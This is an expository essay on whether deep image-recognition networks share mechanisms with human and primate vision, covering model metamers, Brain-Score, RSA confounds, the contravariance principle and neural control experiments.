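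When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, so both were wrong. Networks that had also learned what images look like predicted human ratings best. For digits, the best network modeled separately how each digit can appear. For CIFAR-10, the best was a joint energy-based model, a type that Chang Ortega and colleagues later trained at 11 settings. An ordinary classifier with the same design did worse, but the energy-based model also refined its reading of each image in 20 steps, so its training may not be the only reason it did better.

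No network reached even the lower bound of the noise ceiling. The ranking changed on ordinary images, where an ImageNet classifier retrained on CIFAR-10 predicted people's ratings best, so a researcher who used only those images would have preferred that classifier.

Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. A digit classifier that had also trained on images without digits still classified patterns that meant nothing to people as digits. Adversarial training helped more. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, networks trained this way matched human judgments about as well as the energy-based model. The effect of scale is still unknown, because these were small networks with ten categories each. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, each pair of networks would have 999,000 possible disagreements, so researchers would have to sample them.

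### Images that a network can't tell apart

Another way to test a network is to find out which differences between images it ignores. Two different mixtures of light can look like exactly the same colour because they affect the eye's three kinds of colour sensor equally. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks in the following way:

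1. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one layer.
2. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the noise produced nearly the same activations at that layer.
3. They checked that the match was far closer than between two random photographs, and that the network gave both images the same label.

If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in its metamers. About 20 people in each experiment chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers made from early layers looked much like the original photographs. For the last layers of all ten standard networks, people did little better than guessing, and many of the metamers looked like noise. Five of the ten networks had been trained on larger collections than the standard ImageNet set, but their metamers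 were no easier to recognise.

People still struggled to recognise metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained on the repainted photographs that had given ResNet-50 a stronger shape bias, so a preference for texture doesn't fully explain the problem. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, though those from late layers remained harder than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit.

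Adversarial training makes networks' metamers more recognisable, but not simply because it makes the networks harder to fool. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to misleading changes was not significantly related to how recognisable their metamers were. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally hard to fool. The version that smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the version with a first stage modelled on V1.

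Across 26 networks, Brain-Score's neural scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT had no significant relation to how well people recognised the networks' metamers.

### Why other networks fail to recognise them too

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally couldn't recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. A simple example shows how this can happen even when networks agree on every photograph. Suppose two features, a and b, always have the same value in photographs. One network uses only a, another uses only b, and a third uses their average:

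| Image | a | b | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Metamer for the first network | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Training on photographs does not favor any one of these solutions, so different networks can learn different ones. The search for a metamer reveals the difference because it holds a fixed but lets b take any value.

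People and the other networks tended to recognise the same metamers, so many of the differences between a network and people are specific to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these differences, since it also made metamers easier for other networks to recognise. Rajalingham and colleagues found that networks departed from people in similar ways on pictures of objects. The two results are compatible because a search that starts from noise can find network-specific differences that don't show up in pictures of objects.

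Individual people might have peculiarities of their own, which nobody can find by the same method because it would require full access to a brain's responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced these peculiarities in networks, so a system can recognise objects without them. A network can also pass the test without being a good model of vision, since one that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers.

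*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measured the limits of human perception more directly. It altered photographs in directions defined by an adversarially trained ResNet-50's Gram matrices and used people's answers to find the point where each change became noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes based on early layers than to those based on late layers, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as a worse match at early stages. The metamer experiments found the worst match in late layers, but the two results are compatible because metamers test for changes that people notice and that have little effect on the network's responses, whereas *MAME* tested for changes that affect those responses and that people miss.

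### Rearranged parts and line drawings

An object's identity can depend on how its parts are arranged as well as on which parts it has. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, which discusses a critique by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people and networks learned categories of objects from labelled examples. In these examples, both the parts and their arrangement indicated the category. When a new object had the same parts, but a part that had been above another was now below it, people usually put the object in a different category and the networks did not.

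Both responses fit the examples, because the parts alone were enough to get every label right. The result shows that people tend to use the arrangement of the parts without being told to, and that these networks didn't. A network might learn to use the arrangement if it were trained on examples that require it, but people didn't need such examples.

Drawings keep an object's outline but remove most of its texture and colour. For *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022), an artist drew 42 kinds of object twice, once as an accurate line drawing and once as a rougher sketch with distorted outlines. People named the objects about equally well in photographs and drawings, and slightly less well in sketches. The network VGG-16 correctly classified 79% of the photographs, 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches.

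VGG-16's early and middle layers arranged the objects in much the same way for photographs and drawings, but the late layers did not. Singer and colleagues therefore retrained the late layers on about 51,000 drawings. The network then recognised drawings as well as it did photographs, but it still did poorly on sketches. Training on repainted photographs also improved recognition of drawings but not of sketches.

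The first comparison put the network at a disadvantage, since the people had presumably seen many drawings and VGG-16 had trained on photographs. Training on drawings removed that disadvantage, but the network still failed on sketches, so the improvement didn't extend to rougher versions of the same objects. Feather and colleagues note that larger training collections make networks better at recognising line drawings, silhouettes and other unfamiliar kinds of image. But in their own comparison, networks that recognised such images better did not have more recognisable metamers.

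### Texture perception and Brain-Score

A network that relies on texture may not perceive texture as people do. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, using 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "woven" and "bumpy". They computed Gram matrices for each picture at five layers of 12 ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. For each layer, a program then grouped the pictures into 47 clusters without using the human labels.

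They measured the match between clusters and classes by mutual information, which is how much knowing a picture's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class:

mutual information = H(class) − H(class, given the cluster)

H measures uncertainty in bits. With 47 equally common classes, H(class) is log₂ 47, or about 5.55 bits, so a perfect match would score 5.55. The best layer of any network scored about 2.7. That leaves about 2.85 bits of uncertainty, the same as for about seven equally likely classes.

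Networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better. A network's best result correlated with its Brain-Score at −0.17 for the neural benchmarks, −0.03 for the behavioural ones and −0.13 overall, and none of these correlations was significant. With only 12 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The human classes also depend on the words people have for textures, and a picture can be both striped and woven.

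de Paolis and colleagues suggest that texture perception involves mechanisms that networks trained to recognise objects lack, possibly including the use of context. All 12 networks had standard ImageNet training, however, so the results can't show whether adversarial training or larger and more varied image collections would improve the match.

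## Does correspondence show a shared mechanism?

Researchers who think that image networks work somewhat like human vision often reason along these lines:

1. Some network predicts people's judgments and neural responses better than rival models do.
2. The best explanation of such good prediction is that the network and people share features and computations.
3. So the network shares them, at least in part.

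The argument from matching judgments to a shared mechanism is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from a rash to measles. The doctor can go wrong by overlooking another illness that causes the same rash, or if the rash fits several illnesses equally well.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues made the best-known criticism of the argument in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), which was published with 29 commentaries. They conclude that current networks aren't good models of human object recognition, let alone the best ones, and that these networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

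### Better than which rivals, and on which tests

Bowers and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing a model. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers score the model on how well it predicts responses to a varied set of images, averaging over all the ways the images differ. In a controlled experiment, they change one property of the images, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings of the same objects, and check whether the change affects the model and people in the same way.

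Brain-Score relied on prediction. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, its IT scores came from five studies with a total of three monkeys and two very similar image sets. The data for its 18 behavioural benchmarks all came from two papers. One was the study of distorted photographs by Geirhos and colleagues, who manipulated the images to test specific hypotheses. Brain-Score averaged the results across the manipulations, so the score no longer showed which manipulations a network handled as people do.

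With so little data, a ranking can depend heavily on the dataset. Networks' scores on Brain-Score's two V1 datasets correlated at only 0.42. One version of MobileNet ranked in the top ten on one dataset, with a score of 0.783, and below 110th on the other, with 0.245.

Brain-Score also excludes models that can't take photographs as input. One is Irving Biederman's 1987 recognition-by-components theory, which holds that people identify an object from its simple parts and their arrangement. Another is JIM, a neural network that John Hummel and Biederman built in 1992 to implement the theory. Bowers and colleagues argue that both explain a range of experimental findings that current networks don't. They also point out that some classical models of V1, which could be scored, predicted Brain-Score's V1 data substantially better than deep networks did.

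In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply that the critics dispute the leading models without producing alternatives and avoid the public platforms where researchers could compare models. DiCarlo's group considers it unconstructive to build a separate model for each phenomenon. The group, which includes Martin Schrimpf, who started Brain-Score, plans to add new comparisons between models and people.

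Two other commentaries accept more of the criticism. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks' departures from human vision are pervasive, but see no viable alternative to these networks until another kind of model can rival people on visual tasks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), in *Going after the bigger picture*, agree that predictive power isn't sufficient, but call it necessary and a good starting point. They find the older models appealing but too narrow to lead to a general account of vision. They also object that some early studies did run controlled tests. For example, their own 2016 study of shape sensitivity varied shape and category independently, though Bowers and colleagues class it as prediction-based.

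The demand for models that accept images is reasonable, because a theory that starts from an object's parts doesn't explain how the brain finds those parts in an image. But the best model that accepts images may still be a poor one, and critics can show that a model is wrong without having a better one.

Op de Beeck and Bracci expect researchers to keep modifying networks, for example by adding attention or working memory, and say that none of this will lead researchers to dismiss networks. That may be a sensible research plan, but it means no single failure counts against networks in general. Researchers can therefore test the claim of a shared mechanism only for particular networks.

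Bowers sees some progress since then. In an early 2026 comment on the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, he mentions a Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail. But he thinks reviewers still prefer reports of similarities to reports of differences. Machine-learning conferences had rejected his group's toolkit of psychological experiments three times, and one reviewer objected that the results wouldn't show how to improve the models.

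### How the wrong feature can predict well

A network can also predict human responses well by using a feature that merely tends to occur with the one people use. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 500 animals and 500 vehicles. Nine in ten of the animals stand on grass, but only one in ten of the vehicles do:

| | On grass | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 450 | 50 |
| Vehicles | 50 | 450 |

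One system detects animals and ignores the background, while another detects grass and labels anything on it an animal. They give the same answer for 900 of the 1,000 photographs. Their responses correlate at 0.8, so the grass detector's responses account for 64% of the variance in the animal detector's. In RSA, their tables of dissimilarities correlate at about 0.64.

These figures depend on where the animals and vehicles were photographed. If half the animals and half the vehicles were on grass, the two systems would agree only half the time, as often as by chance. Collecting a million more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change the figures, and neither would testing on held-out photographs, because animals stand on grass in those too.

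Real networks do use such cues. Linsley and Serre describe a vision transformer that relied on background features such as grass to recognise a hare, while people looked almost exclusively at the animal's head. In a 2020 experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, researchers added pixels to photographs to reveal each one's category. Networks learned to classify by the pixels instead of the objects, even when the only clue was a single pixel that people could hardly see.

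In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues tested whether a network that relies on such a clue can still get a high RSA score. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and others on images with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. The pixel-trained networks classified perfectly with the pixel and close to chance without it.

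In one version, the researchers positioned the pixels so that the distances between them mirrored the ordinary network's distances between categories. If that network represented cats and dogs as similar, for example, their pixels were close together. On images with these pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was nearly as high as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the positions didn't mirror the ordinary network's distances, or when the test images had no added pixels.

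They then did the same with recordings from monkey IT cortex, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched IT as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures. But they had positioned the patches using the monkeys' dissimilarity table, so the network's images encoded the dissimilarities it was scored against. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches. The experiment shows that a high score doesn't require shared features, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks get their scores in a similar way.

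A further experiment with human IT data was less contrived, because the pixel positions followed only the usual grouping of the categories, with animate things apart from inanimate ones and faces apart from bodies. The resulting network again matched IT as well as an ordinary network did. Colour and texture may well follow the same grouping, since a cat resembles a dog more than a ship in most respects. Dujmović and colleagues think it plausible that such properties have raised published scores, but acknowledge that their results can't show whether they have.

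RSA can also mislead when nobody has planted a clue, because it gives most weight to the features a network represents most strongly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks represent some of the features they compute more strongly than others.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, looked for a background effect in one of Brain-Score's IT datasets. They fitted the usual regression, then tested it on 168 pairs of pictures that showed the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. For all four networks tested, the explained variance fell by more than half when the network was given a different background from the one the monkey saw.

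Part of that fall would occur even with a perfect model, because IT also responds to backgrounds. If the object and the background each account for half the variance in IT responses, a perfect copy of IT given the wrong background would match only the half due to the object. Its responses would correlate with the recorded ones at 0.5, so the variance explained would drop from 100% to 25%. A fair standard would be how well one monkey's responses can be predicted from those of another monkey that saw the swapped pictures.

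On the view philosophers call holism, which Dujmović and colleagues discuss, a representation is just a pattern of similarities, so the patch network did share IT's representation. Holism makes the claim of shared representation easier to defend but much less interesting, because two systems could share a representation even if one recognised objects by their shape and the other by a coloured patch. The similarity would also depend on which images were chosen.

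### Prediction from many features

A network may also predict brain responses well because it has many different features. Bowers and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner that networks whose representations vary along more dimensions better predict responses in visual cortex, whatever their design or training. With enough different features, a regression may find a combination that fits the brain's responses even if the brain computes them differently from the network.

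*Contravariance Theory*, by Daniel Yamins and Aran Nayebi (2026), rejects this explanation because early layers match early visual areas and later layers match later ones, an order that a large supply of features alone wouldn't produce. The order may be less reliable than it seems, though. Bowers and colleagues cite an fMRI study by Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) that did not find it for familiar objects. For unfamiliar objects, no layer of any network matched the brain well. Yamins and Nayebi respond to similar exceptions on Brain-Score by arguing that the V1 and V2 data come from a small, specialised set of textures, too limited to show which layer corresponds to which area.

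### Affirming the consequent

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, who study how scientists reason with models, say that claims of shared mechanism often rest on a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Researchers assume that a network that works like the brain will predict the brain's responses, then conclude that a network that predicts those responses must work like the brain. This is like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when a street-cleaning lorry could have wet it.

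In an example from a 2021 paper, a digital clock perfectly predicts what a mechanical clock will show, even though one has a circuit and the other has gears. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that different mechanisms can carry out the same function.

The charge is correct if someone presents the argument as a proof. But scientists often infer causes from effects, and the inference can be reasonable without being certain. Its strength depends on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false:

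odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the mechanism is shared / probability if it isn't)

Suppose the odds that a network shares a mechanism with humans start out even. If a network with the mechanism has a 90% chance of a high score and one without it has a 60% chance, a high score raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If another test would be passed by 90% of networks with the mechanism but only 10% of those without it, passing raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Bowers and colleagues recommend a similar idea called severe testing, which holds that a result is poor evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of exposing the claim's flaws.

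Nobody knows the real probabilities, but networks with very different designs often score equally well on neural benchmarks, so a high score can't be rare among networks that work differently from the brain. Behavioural data have a similar problem. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* simulated odd-one-out choices from each of 20 networks, then fitted all 20 networks to each set of choices. Even with millions of choices, the network that had produced them fitted best less than 80% of the time.

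### Hard tasks and few solutions

The strongest defence of the inference is that networks and brains solve difficult problems, which may have few solutions. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike those systems will be. Clocks can work in many ways because telling the time is easy, but recognising any object from any angle is much harder, so fewer kinds of system should be able to do it.

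Cao and Yamins also use a no-miracles argument, which philosophers of science usually apply to successful theories. Researchers train a network to recognise objects, not to imitate neurons. If its features then predict neurons' responses well, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the network had nothing important in common with the brain.

The grass example shows why the principle is appealing and where it is limited. The grass detector labels 90% of the photographs correctly, so requiring 99% accuracy would rule it out. But if every animal in the collection stood on grass and no vehicle did, the detector would meet any accuracy requirement. For a task to be hard in the sense the principle needs, its images must be varied enough that shortcuts fail.

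Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a version of the principle. They call two layers weakly aligned if one fixed weighted recombination, plus a constant, turns the activations of one into those of the other. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then in the earlier of the two

share of units that match individually ≥ m / d

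where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units that the task requires there. If a layer has 512 units and the task requires at least 384, at least 75% of the units must match. The proof uses the fact that a typical unit stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises, which puts a kink in its response. Weighted sums can't remove or move the kinks, so two layers can be weakly aligned before and after this step only if their kinks are in the same places.

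A second set of theorems shows that if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at the final layer, their earlier layers must also match, except in cases so rare that randomly chosen weights would never produce one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They suggest that researchers stop looking for the right measure of similarity, because a match on a loose measure will imply a match on a strict one.

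The theorems are conditional, and nobody has shown that vision meets their conditions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open how close real networks and brains come to having no redundant units, though they speculate that saving energy favours this in brains. Training might also lead networks towards the exceptional cases, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect it. Huang and colleagues changed a network's representations drastically while its outputs stayed almost the same, which suggests that ordinary networks may not meet the conditions. But the measure they used, CKA, may have picked up differences that don't matter for the task, as Yamins and Nayebi show it can.

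The theorems also assume that the two systems reach the same result, but networks and people still differ in which individual images they get wrong. They may not be doing the same task either. Bowers and colleagues doubt that evolution optimised human vision for classifying images. They describe vision as inferring which objects are present, which supports reasoning about a scene as well as naming things in it. Evolution also modifies what already exists. The human spine is prone to injury because it evolved from a horizontal one, and an engineer optimising for upright walking might have designed it differently.

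*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that networks match the brain less well as their ImageNet accuracy rises, as Linsley and colleagues found for IT. This is evidence against the idea that harder tasks always bring networks closer to the brain. Höfling and colleagues take such results to mean that recent gains in accuracy come from solutions that aren't brain-like. They suggest that the earlier improvement in the match reflected general-purpose features suited to natural images, which many systems could share but use differently.

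A defender of the contravariance principle can answer that the last few points of ImageNet accuracy depend on telling terrier breeds apart, which the brain didn't evolve to do. This answer preserves the principle, but it also means that high ImageNet accuracy is no longer a reason to expect convergence.

### Driving neurons with designed images

A network that has learned the wrong feature should fail when researchers use it to control neurons. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to model recording sites in monkey V4. A program then adjusted an image's pixels to raise a chosen site's predicted response. When the monkeys saw these images, many sites responded more strongly than they do to natural images. The researchers could also raise one site's activity while keeping the activity of others low, though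 not perfectly.

This is much better evidence than another correlation on photographs, because the designed images separate many features that occur together in photographs. If the model of a neuron that responds to animals had been a grass detector, the program would have produced a field of grass and the neuron would not have responded. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network has features closely related to those that drive V4.

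The result doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because two systems can respond to the same features but compute them differently. V4 is also an intermediate area, so the result doesn't show that networks and monkeys use these features in the same way to recognise objects. Yamins and Nayebi mention such control as a practical benefit, separately from their case for convergence. When researchers use a similar search to make metamers from a network's late layers, people usually can't recognise the images.

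### Useful predictors and explanations

A model can be useful without explaining anything. Op de Beeck and Bracci cite a 2021 study in which networks were better than professors of cognitive neuroscience at predicting which images would activate certain brain regions. A researcher can use such a network to choose images for an expensive scanning session, whatever its mechanism.

Höfling and colleagues use an example to distinguish a tool from a computational model. Features become more complex from V1 to later areas, so a good model of V1 shouldn't be able to predict the later areas with a simple weighted sum. The V-JEPA 2 networks match V1 and later areas about equally well on linear predictivity, which makes them convenient predictors but doubtful models of V1. Matthias Bethge, one of the study's senior researchers, also signed the commentary by DiCarlo and colleagues, which is consistent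 because one can want shared public tests and also want them to be stricter.

An explanation should also let us predict what would happen if things were different. The grass detector predicts 90% of the animal detector's answers, but it predicts the wrong answer for a cow on a road.

Cao and Yamins hold that understanding a system means knowing how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it. On this view, a network could help explain vision even if nobody can say what each unit does, because researchers can show that training on a certain task produces certain features. For example, early layers of AlexNet contain detectors for edges at particular angles, much like many V1 neurons, although its designers trained it only to label images correctly. Researchers can inspect this shared feature directly instead of inferring it from a benchmark score.

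Such an explanation doesn't have to be complete. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* describes defenders who claim only that some of a network's structure accurately represents the visual system. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA can't establish even a mechanistic account of how the brain recognises objects, because a high RSA score fits too many different mechanisms. At most, the network then shows one way a system could recognise objects.

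### What interventions can show

Changing how a network is trained can show what causes a match. Linsley and Serre report that training on people's ClickMe marks, which improved predictions of IT, also made leading networks significantly more like people. They conclude that the problem is training data and objectives, whereas Bowers and colleagues emphasise design. The result shows that these networks could learn more human-like features, but not how people acquire them, since children aren't taught with marked photographs. Linsley and Serre therefore also recommend more natural training, such as on moving three-dimensional scenes or on predicting what comes next.

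Images in which cues conflict show which features each system relies on, and researchers can create such conflicts in otherwise natural scenes. An image of a cow on a motorway, for example, separates the animal from the grass it usually appears with, but is still hard to recognise. Such images address both Yamins and Nayebi's warning that very simple experiments allow too many solutions and Bowers and colleagues' warning that uncontrolled photographs hide confounds.

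Neither kind of experiment shows which internal signals a system uses. A region may carry information about the background that plays no part in naming the object, and a regression will still find it. To test whether a system uses a signal, researchers can switch off units in a network and the neurons those units predict best in a monkey, then compare the resulting mistakes. If the network loses the ability to recognize animals only on grass, but the monkey loses it on every background, their mechanisms differ even though the units predict the neurons well.

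If both systems made the same mistakes on images chosen to separate the likely features, that would be strong evidence that the signals do the same job. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the fitted mapping might have paired the units with the wrong neurons. Even matching mistakes would not show how each system computes the signals.
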